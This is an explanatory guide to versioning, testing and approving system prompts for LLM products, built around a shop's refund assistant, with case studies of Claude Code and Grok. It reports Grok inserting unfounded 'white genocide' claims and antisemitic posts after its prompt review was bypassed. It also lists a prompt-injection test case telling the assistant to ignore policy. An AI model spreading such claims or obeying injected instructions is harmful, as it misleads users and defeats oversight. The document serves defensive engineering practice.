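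Prompts also depend on the tools they mention. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analysed system prompts from four community collections, which include leaked prompts, and found that most of the text was operational material, such as tool instructions, formatting rules and fixed references. Such a prompt can become wrong without being edited, for instance when a developer renames a tool it mentions. The paper recommends checking prompts for outdated references and contradictory instructions.

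### A release bundle for the refund assistant

A release bundle contains the prompt and the parts the shop tested with it. It can also include the test results and the name of the person who approved the combination. The shop's bundle might look like this.

| Part | What the shop records |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Refund assistant, release 41 |
| Fingerprint | 7f3a90c2 |
| Prompt | The full system prompt, with empty slots for the customer's name and order number |
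| Model | The vendor's dated identifier for one fixed version |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, and a maximum reply length |
| Tools | Look up an order, issue a refund, send a message; each with its description and inputs |
| Documents | Returns policy of 1 September |
| Filters | Output filter, version 6 |
| Refund limit | £50 without approval, £1,000 a day |
| Test results | 288 of 300 past claims handled correctly, with a list of the 12 failures |
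| Approver | R. Patel, returns manager, 14 September |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the contents. If anyone changes a single comma in the prompt, the program will almost certainly produce a different code, so the shop can check whether the live assistant matches what Patel approved. The calculation should cover everything that affects behaviour but leave out the test results and the approver, because otherwise Patel's signature would change the fingerprint. The test report and the approval can each include the fingerprint instead.

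Many vendors offer both a general model name, which can move to a newer version, and a dated identifier for one version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes using only the general name as a fault, because the system's behaviour can then change without any edit to the code. Using the dated identifier, called pinning, may not be enough to prevent such changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one case where the same experiment on the same dated identifier gave opposite results a month apart.

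The payment system still enforces the refund limit, and the figure in the bundle is only a check. When the program starts, it can compare that figure with the limit on the payment key and stop if they differ.

Some inputs can't go into a bundle. The shop can include a copy of its returns policy, but not its order database, which changes with every sale. For inputs like the database, the program has to log what the assistant retrieved for each claim.

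### One edit, from draft to rollback

Release 41 requires a photo of the damage. Release 42 is the employee's edit from the earlier example, which drops that requirement.

A reviewer starts by comparing the new text with the old. Git compares files line by line, which suits code better than prose. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between prompts and a platform built around source files and their lines. If a whole paragraph of the prompt sits on one line, Git may mark the whole paragraph as changed, and the reviewer has to find the missing photo herself. A word-by-word comparison makes this easier, but it can't show how the assistant's behaviour will change (tianpan.co), so she also needs test results for both versions.

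The employee's message matters too. "Stop requiring a photo, to reduce complaints" gives the reviewer something to object to, while "Update prompt" doesn't.

Once the shop has stored release 42, nobody should be able to change it, including the person who wrote it. If that person later corrects a typo, the corrected text becomes release 43. Otherwise, two log entries that both name release 42 could refer to different texts.

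A stored release takes effect only when the label "live" points to it. The program looks up that label, which still points to release 41, so it won't use release 42 until Patel moves the label. ilovedevops recommends this separation between writing a prompt and activating it in *Versioning Prompts Without Going Insane*. It lets employees draft freely while the shop controls what customers receive.

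From then on, the program records the release identifier with every reply and tool call. PromptLayer, which sells prompt-management software, advises teams to use the same identifier in logs, test runs and release notes so they can search for it after an incident. When a clerk questions a refund, the shop can find the release that produced it and every other refund made under that release.

Reproducing the mistake takes more information than the record of the bundle contains. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) lists what developers need to capture: the prompt with its instructions and examples, the model version and settings, the conversation so far, and the results of any tools. The last two aren't in the bundle, so they have to come from the log. Even with all this information, the model may give a different answer the second time, so a developer should rerun the case several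 times before deciding that the prompt caused the mistake.

On Thursday a clerk notices refunds without photos. Patel rolls back the release by moving the "live" label to release 41, so new conversations use the old bundle again. A rollback should restore the whole bundle, because the old prompt may not work with the new parts. If release 42 also renamed an input of the refund tool, restoring only the prompt would create a combination that nobody had tested.

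### What rollback cannot undo

Moving the label takes seconds, but release 42 has been live since Monday. Suppose the assistant settled 25 claims a day for three days, and one customer in five sent no photo. The shop has paid about 15 claims that the assistant would have questioned under release 41, which at £35 each comes to £525. Some of those claims were probably honest, so a clerk needs to check each one, and the shop may decide that recovering the money isn't worth the effort.

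The shop can't unsend its messages either. If the assistant told a customer on Wednesday that she didn't need a photo, she will reasonably expect her money on Friday. The shop can search the log for promises made under release 42 and decide as a group which to honour, instead of leaving each clerk to improvise.

Conversations in progress are harder to handle. The program sends the earlier messages to the model with each new request, so after the rollback the model receives a prompt that requires a photo and a conversation in which the assistant has already waived that requirement. The model might follow either. If the fault is minor, such as an awkward phrase, the shop could let open conversations finish under the release they started with. If the fault costs money, passing those conversations to a clerk seems safer.

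Requests waiting for approval also remain after a rollback. A clerk may open one on Friday that release 42 created on Wednesday, so the shop should cancel these requests and have release 41 reassess the claims. If the assistant writes notes on customers' records, a note such as "photo not required" can also affect later claims until someone deletes it.

Noticing a fault early therefore matters far more than moving the label quickly. A rollback that took an hour instead of a minute would have led to perhaps one more bad refund, while noticing the problem on Monday evening would have prevented about ten.

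### In the code repository or in a separate registry

The shop can keep its prompts in the same repository as the program's code. A prompt change then goes through the same review as a code change and reaches customers with the next software release. Code.mil recommends that teams keep system prompts and agents' behaviour files under version control with restricted write access, and review them as carefully as application code. It treats these files as possible attack targets, since someone who can edit an agent's instructions may not need to break into any other system.

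The alternative is a prompt registry, a separate service from which the program fetches its prompt while running. An employee can then change the prompt without a software release. *Prompt Engineering*, an unsigned online guide, lists useful features such as a view for comparing versions, a history of each version's test scores, and separate versions for testing and live use. A registry suits organisations where the people who understand the policy don't write code. The returns manager, for example, can correct a misleading sentence without waiting for next week's release.

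The same speed makes it easy to bypass review. If every employee with a registry login can move the "live" label, the photo requirement could disappear without a developer or a manager looking at the change. A registry also separates the prompt from code that depends on it. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt whose developers had changed "Buy some movies" to "Watch some movies" but left the action tag as "[BUY]". That mistake was within a single prompt. When the instruction is in a registry and the code that acts on the tag is in a repository, different people may review the instruction and the code.

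A program that always fetches the default version of a prompt can also start using a new one without its owner choosing it. Adobe's developer documentation explains that a default prompt may change while older versions remain available by name. A program that requests a version by name keeps the prompt it was tested with until its owner switches. It should also keep a local copy of the approved version, because a registry failure could otherwise stop it from answering customers.

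The repository looks like the better place to write and review the refund assistant's prompts because the tools and permission rules are already there. The shop could then publish each approved bundle to a registry and use the label to switch between bundles. Who can move the label matters more than where the text is stored. A new release would need a named reviewer, but any manager on duty might be allowed to move the label back to the previous approved release, so the safer change would also be the quicker one.

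### What studies of prompt maintenance have found

Most of the evidence on how developers maintain prompts comes from public repositories. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 repositories, up to August 2024. Of the 931 commits involved, 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt change in their message. Of those, 142 contained only general descriptions such as "Update prompts", and the other 62 (6.7% of all the commits) gave some detail. Commits often include other work, so some messages may have described a new feature and left out the prompt that came with it. A developer searching the commit messages for a specific prompt edit, such as one that removed a photo requirement, would usually find nothing.

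Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to check whether documented changes had worked, but they could run suitable tests for only 7 of 101 projects. The model's responses changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The more useful finding is that the other 94 projects lacked usable test cases or depended on inputs that outsiders couldn't reconstruct. A release bundle with its test results would have supplied much of what was missing.

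Contradictory instructions were fairly rare. A language model flagged 205 changes as possibly inconsistent, and the researchers confirmed 15 of them. In one, a developer reduced the size of each code block from 400 lines to 150 at the top of the prompt but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the bottom. There may be more contradictions that the model missed.

Li and colleagues found that 10.1% of the 24,800 prompts in 92 prompt-only repositories were exact duplicates. Copies are a maintenance problem because correcting one leaves the others wrong. If the shop pasted its thirty-day rule into the prompts for the drafting tool, the refund assistant and the automated reviewer, it would have to update all three when the rule changed. The study is weak evidence about how companies manage prompts today, however. Eight repositories contained about 91% of the prompts, most of the 92 were collections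 for people to browse rather than parts of working software, and the repositories date from 2021 to 2023.

Instruction files for coding agents are closer to the refund assistant's prompt, since an agent reads them before it acts. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files in 1,925 repositories. Depending on the product, developers had changed 59% to 67% of the files more than once, typically one to three days apart. In a sample of 100 later commits, 92 added, corrected or removed an instruction, and the rest only made changes such as reformatting. An organisation that treats these files as documentation would miss most of the changes to its agents' instructions.

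The files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found additions in 66 of the 100 commits and deletions in far fewer. Each addition may be reasonable, but someone has to read the whole file to notice that a new rule conflicts with an old one. In a separate sample of 332 files, 14.8% contained instructions about security. The other files may not need them if the team enforces its security rules outside the file, where they are harder to get around.

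Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, followed 3,159 agent skills, which are folders of instructions for particular jobs. Of the 2,608 skills whose first and last versions differed, 55% had gained or lost a rule or a step in a procedure. In 29% of the commits that revised a skill, developers also changed the agent's configuration files. Restoring only the old instructions after such a commit would leave them running with the newer configuration, which supports restoring both as a bundle.

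Only 0.4% of the commit titles named a model version. Developers may seldom revise a skill because of a new model, or they may do so without recording the reason. Either way, a later maintainer will rarely learn from the titles which model the instructions were written for.

Another 37.6% of the commits carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot. This is close to the share for other commits in the same repositories, so agents don't seem to edit skills unusually often. Still, rules about who may change the instructions now have to cover agents as well as employees. The shop should give its refund assistant no write access to its own prompt, and should review a coding agent's proposed edits the same way it reviews a person's.

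These studies describe what developers change and how well they record it. None compares teams that version their prompts with teams that don't, so the case for release bundles is based on the reasoning about faults and rollbacks rather than a measured fall in errors.

### What "major" and "minor" can mean

Many software projects number their releases in three parts, such as 2.1.3. As *ComBeautify* (2026) explains, a correction that doesn't break anything raises the last number (the patch), a compatible new feature raises the middle one (minor), and an incompatible change raises the first (major). This works reasonably well for code because there is a practical test for incompatibility. A change is major if a program that relied on the old version fails with the new one.

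Several guides adapt the scheme to prompts, but they define a major change differently. The table shows how three of them would classify the edit that dropped the photo.

| Guide | What raises the major number | Number for the photo edit |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Engineering* | A breaking change to the format of the output | Patch, because only the wording of the prompt changed |
| ilovedevops | Changed behaviour that could affect other systems | Patch if the employee thinks the meaning is the same; major if she realises it isn't |
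| tianpan.co | A change that forces users of the output to update their code or tests | Probably minor, if the existing tests still pass |

The edit that cost the shop £525 could therefore be released as a patch under two of these schemes. The schemes were designed mainly to protect other programs, and they are useful for that. In Adobe's example, a developer adds a required input to a summarising prompt and changes its output to a structured format. Any program that expected plain text would fail, so Adobe suggests publishing the new prompt under a new name and leaving the old one available. Other programs can then keep using the old prompt, but a customer whose refund depends on the prompt can't choose which version is used.

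Rewording a prompt can also have unexpected effects. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that a single word noticeably changed a model's measured behaviour, so an employee who labels an edit a "patch" because it changes only one word is guessing at its effect.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that adding or deleting rules affects a model's answers more than editing prose or examples does. They gave 16 open-weight models requests that called for a newly added rule, such as one naming a command to run. The share of answers that followed the rule rose from about 25% with the old skill to 66% with the new one. Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points. When a revision altered only prose or examples, compliance with the existing rules changed by less than two points on average.

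This suggests that, as a default, adding or removing a rule should never count as a patch. The evidence is narrower than that advice because the rules all named a command, path or identifier, and an answer could pass the check just by repeating the name. The effects were also smaller for agents doing real tasks. With the new rule, they took the required action 23 points more often, or about 12 points more often when they had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill. Rewording prose had a small effect on average, but an occasional rewording could still have a large one.

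A better approach is to run the tests before choosing the version number. Similarly, *Prompt Versioning and Change Management in Production AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) proposes that a "patch" that measurably changes the test results should have been a minor or major release. The shop could call a release major if it changes which refunds the assistant pays, minor if it changes only what the replies contain, and a patch if the tests detect neither change.

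The number is only as reliable as the tests. If every one of the shop's 300 test claims includes a photo, releases 41 and 42 may give identical results, and the photo edit becomes a patch again. Even if the 300 claims are a random sample of real ones and show no difference, the edit could still affect up to 1% of real claims, at 95% confidence. A size threshold wouldn't help much either, because a change in 1% of replies is trivial if it concerns greetings and serious if it concerns payments.

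A shop with one refund assistant may not need three-part version numbers. PromptLayer considers whole numbers sufficient for many teams, and the fingerprint already shows whether anything has changed. Patel would learn more from a sentence written beside each release after the tests, such as "Release 42 pays claims without a photo".

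## Testing and approving a change to a prompt

Patel can only write "Release 42 pays claims without a photo" if somebody has given both releases a claim without a photo. In the earlier example nobody had, and the shop learned of the problem from a clerk after three days of payments. A release sequence makes it more likely that the shop discovers this before it pays anyone. For the refund assistant, the sequence could have seven steps:

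1. An employee proposes new wording and gives a reason, and the shop builds a release bundle from it.
2. A program runs the regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that the shop reruns after each change to find behaviour that has got worse.
3. The program runs the live release on the same cases and lists every case where the two releases act differently.
4. A named person other than the author reads the change and the list, then approves or rejects the release.
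5. The new release handles a small share of customers.
6. The shop monitors what that release pays and promises, against limits it chose beforehand.
7. The shop moves everyone to the new release, or moves the trial customers back to the old one.

The comparison with the live release would have exposed the photo edit. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deciding when a language-model system should answer, decline or call a person, measures the difference between two versions as the share of requests whose outcome changes:

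$$D = \Pr[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)]$$

Here *g* is the type of outcome for request *x*, which for the shop could be "pay", "refuse", "ask for more information" or "pass to a clerk". If 60 of the 300 test claims lack a photo, and release 42 pays all of them where release 41 asked for the photo, *D* is 20%. A change in outcome may be an improvement, so Patel mainly uses the comparison to find which claims to read. *D* also doesn't detect a reply that takes the right action but states the wrong deadline, so the shop has to score correctness separately.

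### Updates the shop didn't make

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends running the tests after every change to the code or the model version, as well as the prompt. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) adds changes to the documents a system searches. Zhou notes that in regulated fields, a large enough shift in the system's behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

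A provider can also change its model while the prompt stays the same, and the shop may not know. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect this, in which a program regularly sends the model a very short request and records the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A shift in those probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something. Hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months found 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 36 were at companies that host models developed by others, one was at xAI, and none was among OpenAI's 19 services. Observation of the OpenAI services totaled less than seven years, so finding no changes is still consistent with a rate of about 0.4 per service per year.

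Checking one service every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at the prices the study used. But the method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and the shop can't tell from an alarm whether its refunds are affected. The shop could use the alarm to start the regression suite, or run the suite every night instead.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that the company using a model set its own conditions for accepting an update. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 coding tasks, running each task three to five times through the ordinary web interface. Database and login code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but output was less stable on tasks that required strictly formatted data. One model wrote in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped its output in data that nobody had requested.

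In one case, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect that the provider had changed its infrastructure. Chance could also explain the failure, since they found that identical requests could pass in one run and fail in another. The study is too small to establish how often updates cause problems, but it illustrates why a team should test the particular outputs its software relies on.

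If an update fails the tests, the shop can stay on the old version while somebody adapts the prompt, as long as the provider still offers that version by its dated name. If the provider has changed the model under the same name, the shop cannot roll back. It must fix the prompt quickly, switch to another model or give the claims back to the clerks.

### What belongs in the regression suite

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to run after every change. They should cover each main use of the system, known faults and hostile inputs, and the team should keep them under version control alongside the prompt. Besides a random sample of last year's claims, the shop's suite should therefore include a claim with no photo, one made on day 31, an order number that belongs to someone else, and a message telling the assistant to ignore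 the returns policy. When a clerk finds a new kind of mistake, the shop can add that claim to the suite.

Commey's experiment shows why each task needs its own score. Commey tested common additions to prompts, such as general rules for good answers, on two small models running on a desktop computer. Each model had 30 cases in each of three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents, and following instructions about form. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check under three of the five prompts.

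| Model and task | Original prompt | General rules added to the request | Full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, document answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, document answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

With the full prompt, Qwen's total rose from 50 to 65 out of 90, but its passes on document questions fell from 26 to 16. A team that looked only at the total would have released the prompt. For a refund assistant, which answers from a returns policy, the loss on document questions would outweigh the overall gain.

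The fall from 26 to 9 is much too large to be chance, but smaller differences, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16, could easily be chance. Commey wrote both the prompts and the tests, ran each case once, and started from a prompt so weak that Llama failed every extraction case. The checks for document answers tested only for citation marks and expected words. Larger models may well react differently. The result supports testing each prompt change on the prompt's own task, and Commey doesn't claim that general rules are always harmful.

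The conditions for passing can differ by task too. In an example for a coding assistant, Chishti and colleagues require a pass rate above 95% for database code, perfect formatting and no security violations. The shop could accept a few clumsy replies but reject any release that pays a claim without a photo. Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition and say that calibrating them is still an open problem.

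A test suite also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If employees adjust the prompt forty times until the same 300 claims pass, the prompt may suit those claims better than next month's. *RADE* therefore recommends a second, fresh set of cases for each update. The shop could use recent claims that the prompt's author hasn't seen.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose 80% of the assistant's replies meet the shop's standard for clarity and completeness, and Patel wants to know if a new prompt has lowered this to 77%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (80% "power"). If each release answers a different set of claims, the number of claims for each release is

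$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.77, the answer is about 2,900 claims per release.

Running both releases on the same claims needs far fewer. A claim that is hard for one release is usually hard for the other, so comparing them claim by claim removes much of the variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) expresses this through the variance of the difference between two versions' scores:

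$$\sigma_D^2 = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The more closely the two sets of scores move together, the larger the last term and the smaller the variance. For pass-or-fail results, the number of claims is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,q}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *q* is the share of claims whose result changes. If 10% change, Patel needs about 870 claims. Around 57 would get worse and 30 better, and the other 783 would have the same result under both releases. If 20% of results changed, she would need twice as many claims to detect the same three-point fall.

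*FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether models adopt a false answer from a passage they are given, includes a real comparison of this kind. Changing the prompt for one model, DeepSeek-V3, altered the outcome on 27 of 902 items. The model newly adopted the false answer on 22 and stopped adopting it on 5, a net rise of 1.9 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in a thousand tries. This was one of several exploratory comparisons, so the result deserves a little less confidence than that figure suggests.

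If 10% of results change, the shop could reliably detect a fall of about five points with its 300 claims, but it would miss a three-point fall roughly six times in ten. "No significant difference" is therefore weak reassurance. For example, if results got worse on ten claims and better on eight, the estimated change would be −0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to +2.1. Patel would do better to decide before the test how large a fall she can tolerate, then check whether the interval rules it out.

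Running the same 300 claims three times tests less than running 900 different claims, because repetition evens out the variation in the assistant's wording but adds no new kinds of customer. Repetition is more useful for the few cases that must never fail. If the assistant wrongly pays a claim without a photo in 5% of runs, the fault probably won't appear in a single run, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

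### Models as graders

A simple program can check whether the assistant refunded the right amount, but it can't judge whether a reply was clear. Having people read 870 pairs of replies after each edit would be slow, so many teams use another language model to grade them. Commey estimates that model grading costs roughly $10 to $50 per thousand replies, compared with $1,000 or more for people.

Graders make two kinds of mistake, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how these distort a pass rate. Let *θ* be the true share of good replies, *q*₁ the share of good replies that the grader passes, and *q*₀ the share of bad replies that it fails. The grader then reports a pass rate of

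$$\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 70%, a true rate of 80% appears as 78%, and a true rate of 77% appears as 76.2%. The three-point fall therefore appears as 1.8 points. If the shop tests each prompt on a separate set of claims, it would need nearly three times as many claims to detect the smaller fall. The shop can have people grade a sample to estimate both error rates, then correct the reported figure.

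The correction becomes unreliable if the grader treats the two releases differently. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of good replies from 80% to 82% but also makes replies shorter, and the grader tends to mark short replies down. The grader passes 90% of the old release's good replies but only 87% of the new one's, and fails 90% of the bad replies from both. The reported rate falls from 74% to about 73%, even though the replies have improved. More test cases would only make the shop more confident in the wrong answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns of the same reversal when a team estimates a grader's error rates once and applies them to both systems. The shop's clerks should therefore grade some replies from each release.

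*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight grading models on four sets of answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers were shown in the opposite order. Repeated votes from the same model helped very little because it tended to repeat its errors. On one set, the smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

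They also found that newer releases of MiniMax's model weren't reliably better graders than earlier ones. A team that upgrades its grader and its assistant together can't tell which upgrade changed the score. It should upgrade them one at a time, or have the new grader score the old assistant's replies as well.

### Claude Code's instruction to write less

Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. The instruction went live on 16 April 2026, the same day as the model.

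Users had been complaining about Claude Code since early March, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and on 26 March it had introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. The third change was the length limit. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like a general decline. Neither staff use nor the existing tests reproduced the problems at first.

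During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after four days.

Anthropic didn't publish the number of cases behind the 3% drop or explain whether it meant three percentage points, so the figure's precision is unclear. A team that runs twenty evaluations at the 5% significance level should also expect about one false alarm. But the drop appeared for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and reverting one sentence had little downside, so withdrawing it was sensible even on imperfect evidence.

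The weeks of testing didn't help because the tests either didn't cover what the instruction damaged or had too few cases to show it. More time with the same suite wouldn't have fixed either problem. The four days were also partly due to luck, because Anthropic was already investigating the two earlier faults. Without the complaints about those faults, it might have taken much longer to start testing the prompt line by line.

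The instruction also reached users of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic had been preparing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model. It also promised to run a broad suite of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the product less capable will get a waiting period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version, since many had been using builds with different features.

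InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who objected that Anthropic changes the prompt without telling anyone, even after publishing test results obtained with an older one. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the withdrawal. InfoQ calls this claim confirmation but cites nobody else who checked.

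### Starting with a few customers

A gradual release is useful because offline tests, which run before customers see a change, may not predict how the change will affect them. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that a team needs to know whether better test scores went with better results in live use across many past changes, and that showing that its grader agrees with people about individual replies isn't enough. To measure live results, a team runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results.

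Schultzberg turned this into a rule for deciding whether to release a change, drop it or run an A/B test. Applied to 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy, the rule sent every one to an A/B test because the link between offline scores and live results was weak. Those experiments are quite different from refund claims, so a shop might find a stronger link in its own records. It would have to keep checking, because a team that releases changes on offline scores alone stops learning whether those scores still predict live results. Schultzberg suggests sending a random share of such changes to a live test.

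The refund shop is too small to rely on A/B tests for modest differences. Each customer gets only one release, so detecting the three-point fall takes 2,900 claims per release, or nearly eight months at 25 claims a day. A background run would take about five weeks. The new release processes each incoming claim without being able to pay or reply, and the shop compares its proposals with what the live release did. This restores the claim-by-claim comparison, but it can't show how customers would respond to the new replies.

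Large faults show up much sooner. If release 42 had handled a fifth of the customers, it would have received about five claims a day, one of them without a photo. Over three days the shop would have lost about £105 instead of £525. A smaller share would reduce the loss further but delay the discovery of the fault. At 5% of customers, a claim without a photo would arrive only about every four days.

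The shop can avoid most of that trade-off by having a clerk check every payment that the trial release proposes. A clerk can manage five a day, but might not manage 25. The program should also assign customers to the trial, rather than individual messages, so that no customer gets one rule on Monday and another on Tuesday.

Patel should write down the conditions for stopping the trial before it starts. Otherwise, an employee who likes the new prompt can explain away each bad result as it arrives. One payment without a photo could be enough to end the trial, while a slight rise in the average refund might only lead to a closer review.

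### How someone bypassed the review of Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting unfounded claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

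xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person who changed the prompt or publish the exact change. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI also didn't explain how someone got such access without anyone noticing at first. Most of this account rests on xAI's own statements.

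An earlier change of this kind came to light in February, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, since users could read the prompt and xAI reverted the change once they complained. But until xAI reverted it, Grok answered users under an instruction that nobody else had approved.

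The evidence on the promised measures is mixed. Publishing the system prompts has helped outsiders examine Grok. According to The Decoder, the New York Times tested Grok's past system prompts on 41 political questions and compared the answers. In July 2025, however, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to other code that had added old instructions to the prompt, including one about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text wasn't in the published history. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically.

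Publishing a prompt also doesn't stop a company from openly making a bad change. PolitiFact recounts that days before the July posts, xAI had updated its public prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Other things besides the prompt also shape Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in which Grok's answers about Musk and Trump had softened, although xAI said the prompt was the same.

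The monitoring team's record is hard to judge. xAI said its staff noticed the July problem in the morning and started investigating at once, but the faulty update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI hasn't published enough about the new review checks for outsiders to tell whether they work.

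Better tests wouldn't have prevented the May incident, because the person who made the change bypassed the process. The shop can make this harder by having the program reject any release whose fingerprint doesn't match a recorded approval. Editing the live prompt directly would then cause an error instead of putting a new policy into effect. The program should calculate the fingerprint from the complete instructions sent to the model, apart from details such as the customer's name. If the fingerprint covered only the prompt file, other code could still add old instructions afterwards, as happened at xAI in July.

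The person who administers the approval system could still switch the check off. The shop can send an alert to a second manager whenever this happens.

### Stricter approval for wider authority

It makes more sense to match the approval process to the change than to treat every change alike. If a company required two signatures and a month's trial for a corrected typo, employees would soon save up their edits and release them together, or look for a way around the process. If the results got worse after several edits were released together, nobody would know which one was responsible.

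| Change | Example | Evidence | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | A warmer greeting | The regression suite, with no changed actions | One colleague |
| A rule, a document or the model | No photo needed; a new returns policy; a model update | Also a list of every changed action, and a trial on a few customers | The returns manager |
| Wider authority | A new tool; a refund limit of £80 instead of £50 | Also new test cases, deliberate attacks, and the clerks' record on similar claims | The returns manager and whoever is responsible for payments |

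Wider authority needs the strictest approval because it increases how much the shop can lose. The payment system limits the assistant to £50 per refund and £1,000 a day, however badly someone rewrites the prompt. If the shop doubles the daily limit, every later mistake in the prompt can cost twice as much, and an attacker who gets control of the assistant can take more.

The existing tests also provide little evidence about how the assistant will use a new power. A suite built for refunds up to £50 contains no £80 claims, and if the assistant gains a tool for changing delivery addresses, none of the old cases will test it. The assistant could pass all 300 claims and still use the new tool to send parcels to the wrong houses. The shop has to write cases for the new power first, and it could have a clerk approve each use until there is a record to judge.

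It isn't always obvious whether an edit changes only a prompt's wording or also the system's authority, as the photo edit showed, so the person who wrote the edit shouldn't choose its approval level. A program can compare the old and new bundles and require the strictest level if the new one expands the tools, credentials or limits. It can also require the returns manager's approval if any test claim moves from "ask" or "refuse" to "pay".

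The author shouldn't approve the change either. She knows what she meant, so she may not notice that a sentence permits something else. She may also have a reason to want the change, like the employee who hoped for fewer complaints. The xAI employee in February apparently thought the new instruction would help, and a colleague with no stake in it might have asked how it would look to users. Requiring a second person's approval also prevents someone who steals one employee's password from changing the prompt with it alone.

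This separation has to include the tests. If the employee who drops the photo requirement can also change the expected answer for those claims from "ask for a photo" to "pay", the suite will still pass. The shop should show Patel any edited test beside the edited prompt, and keep the old expected answers in the comparison until she approves the new ones.
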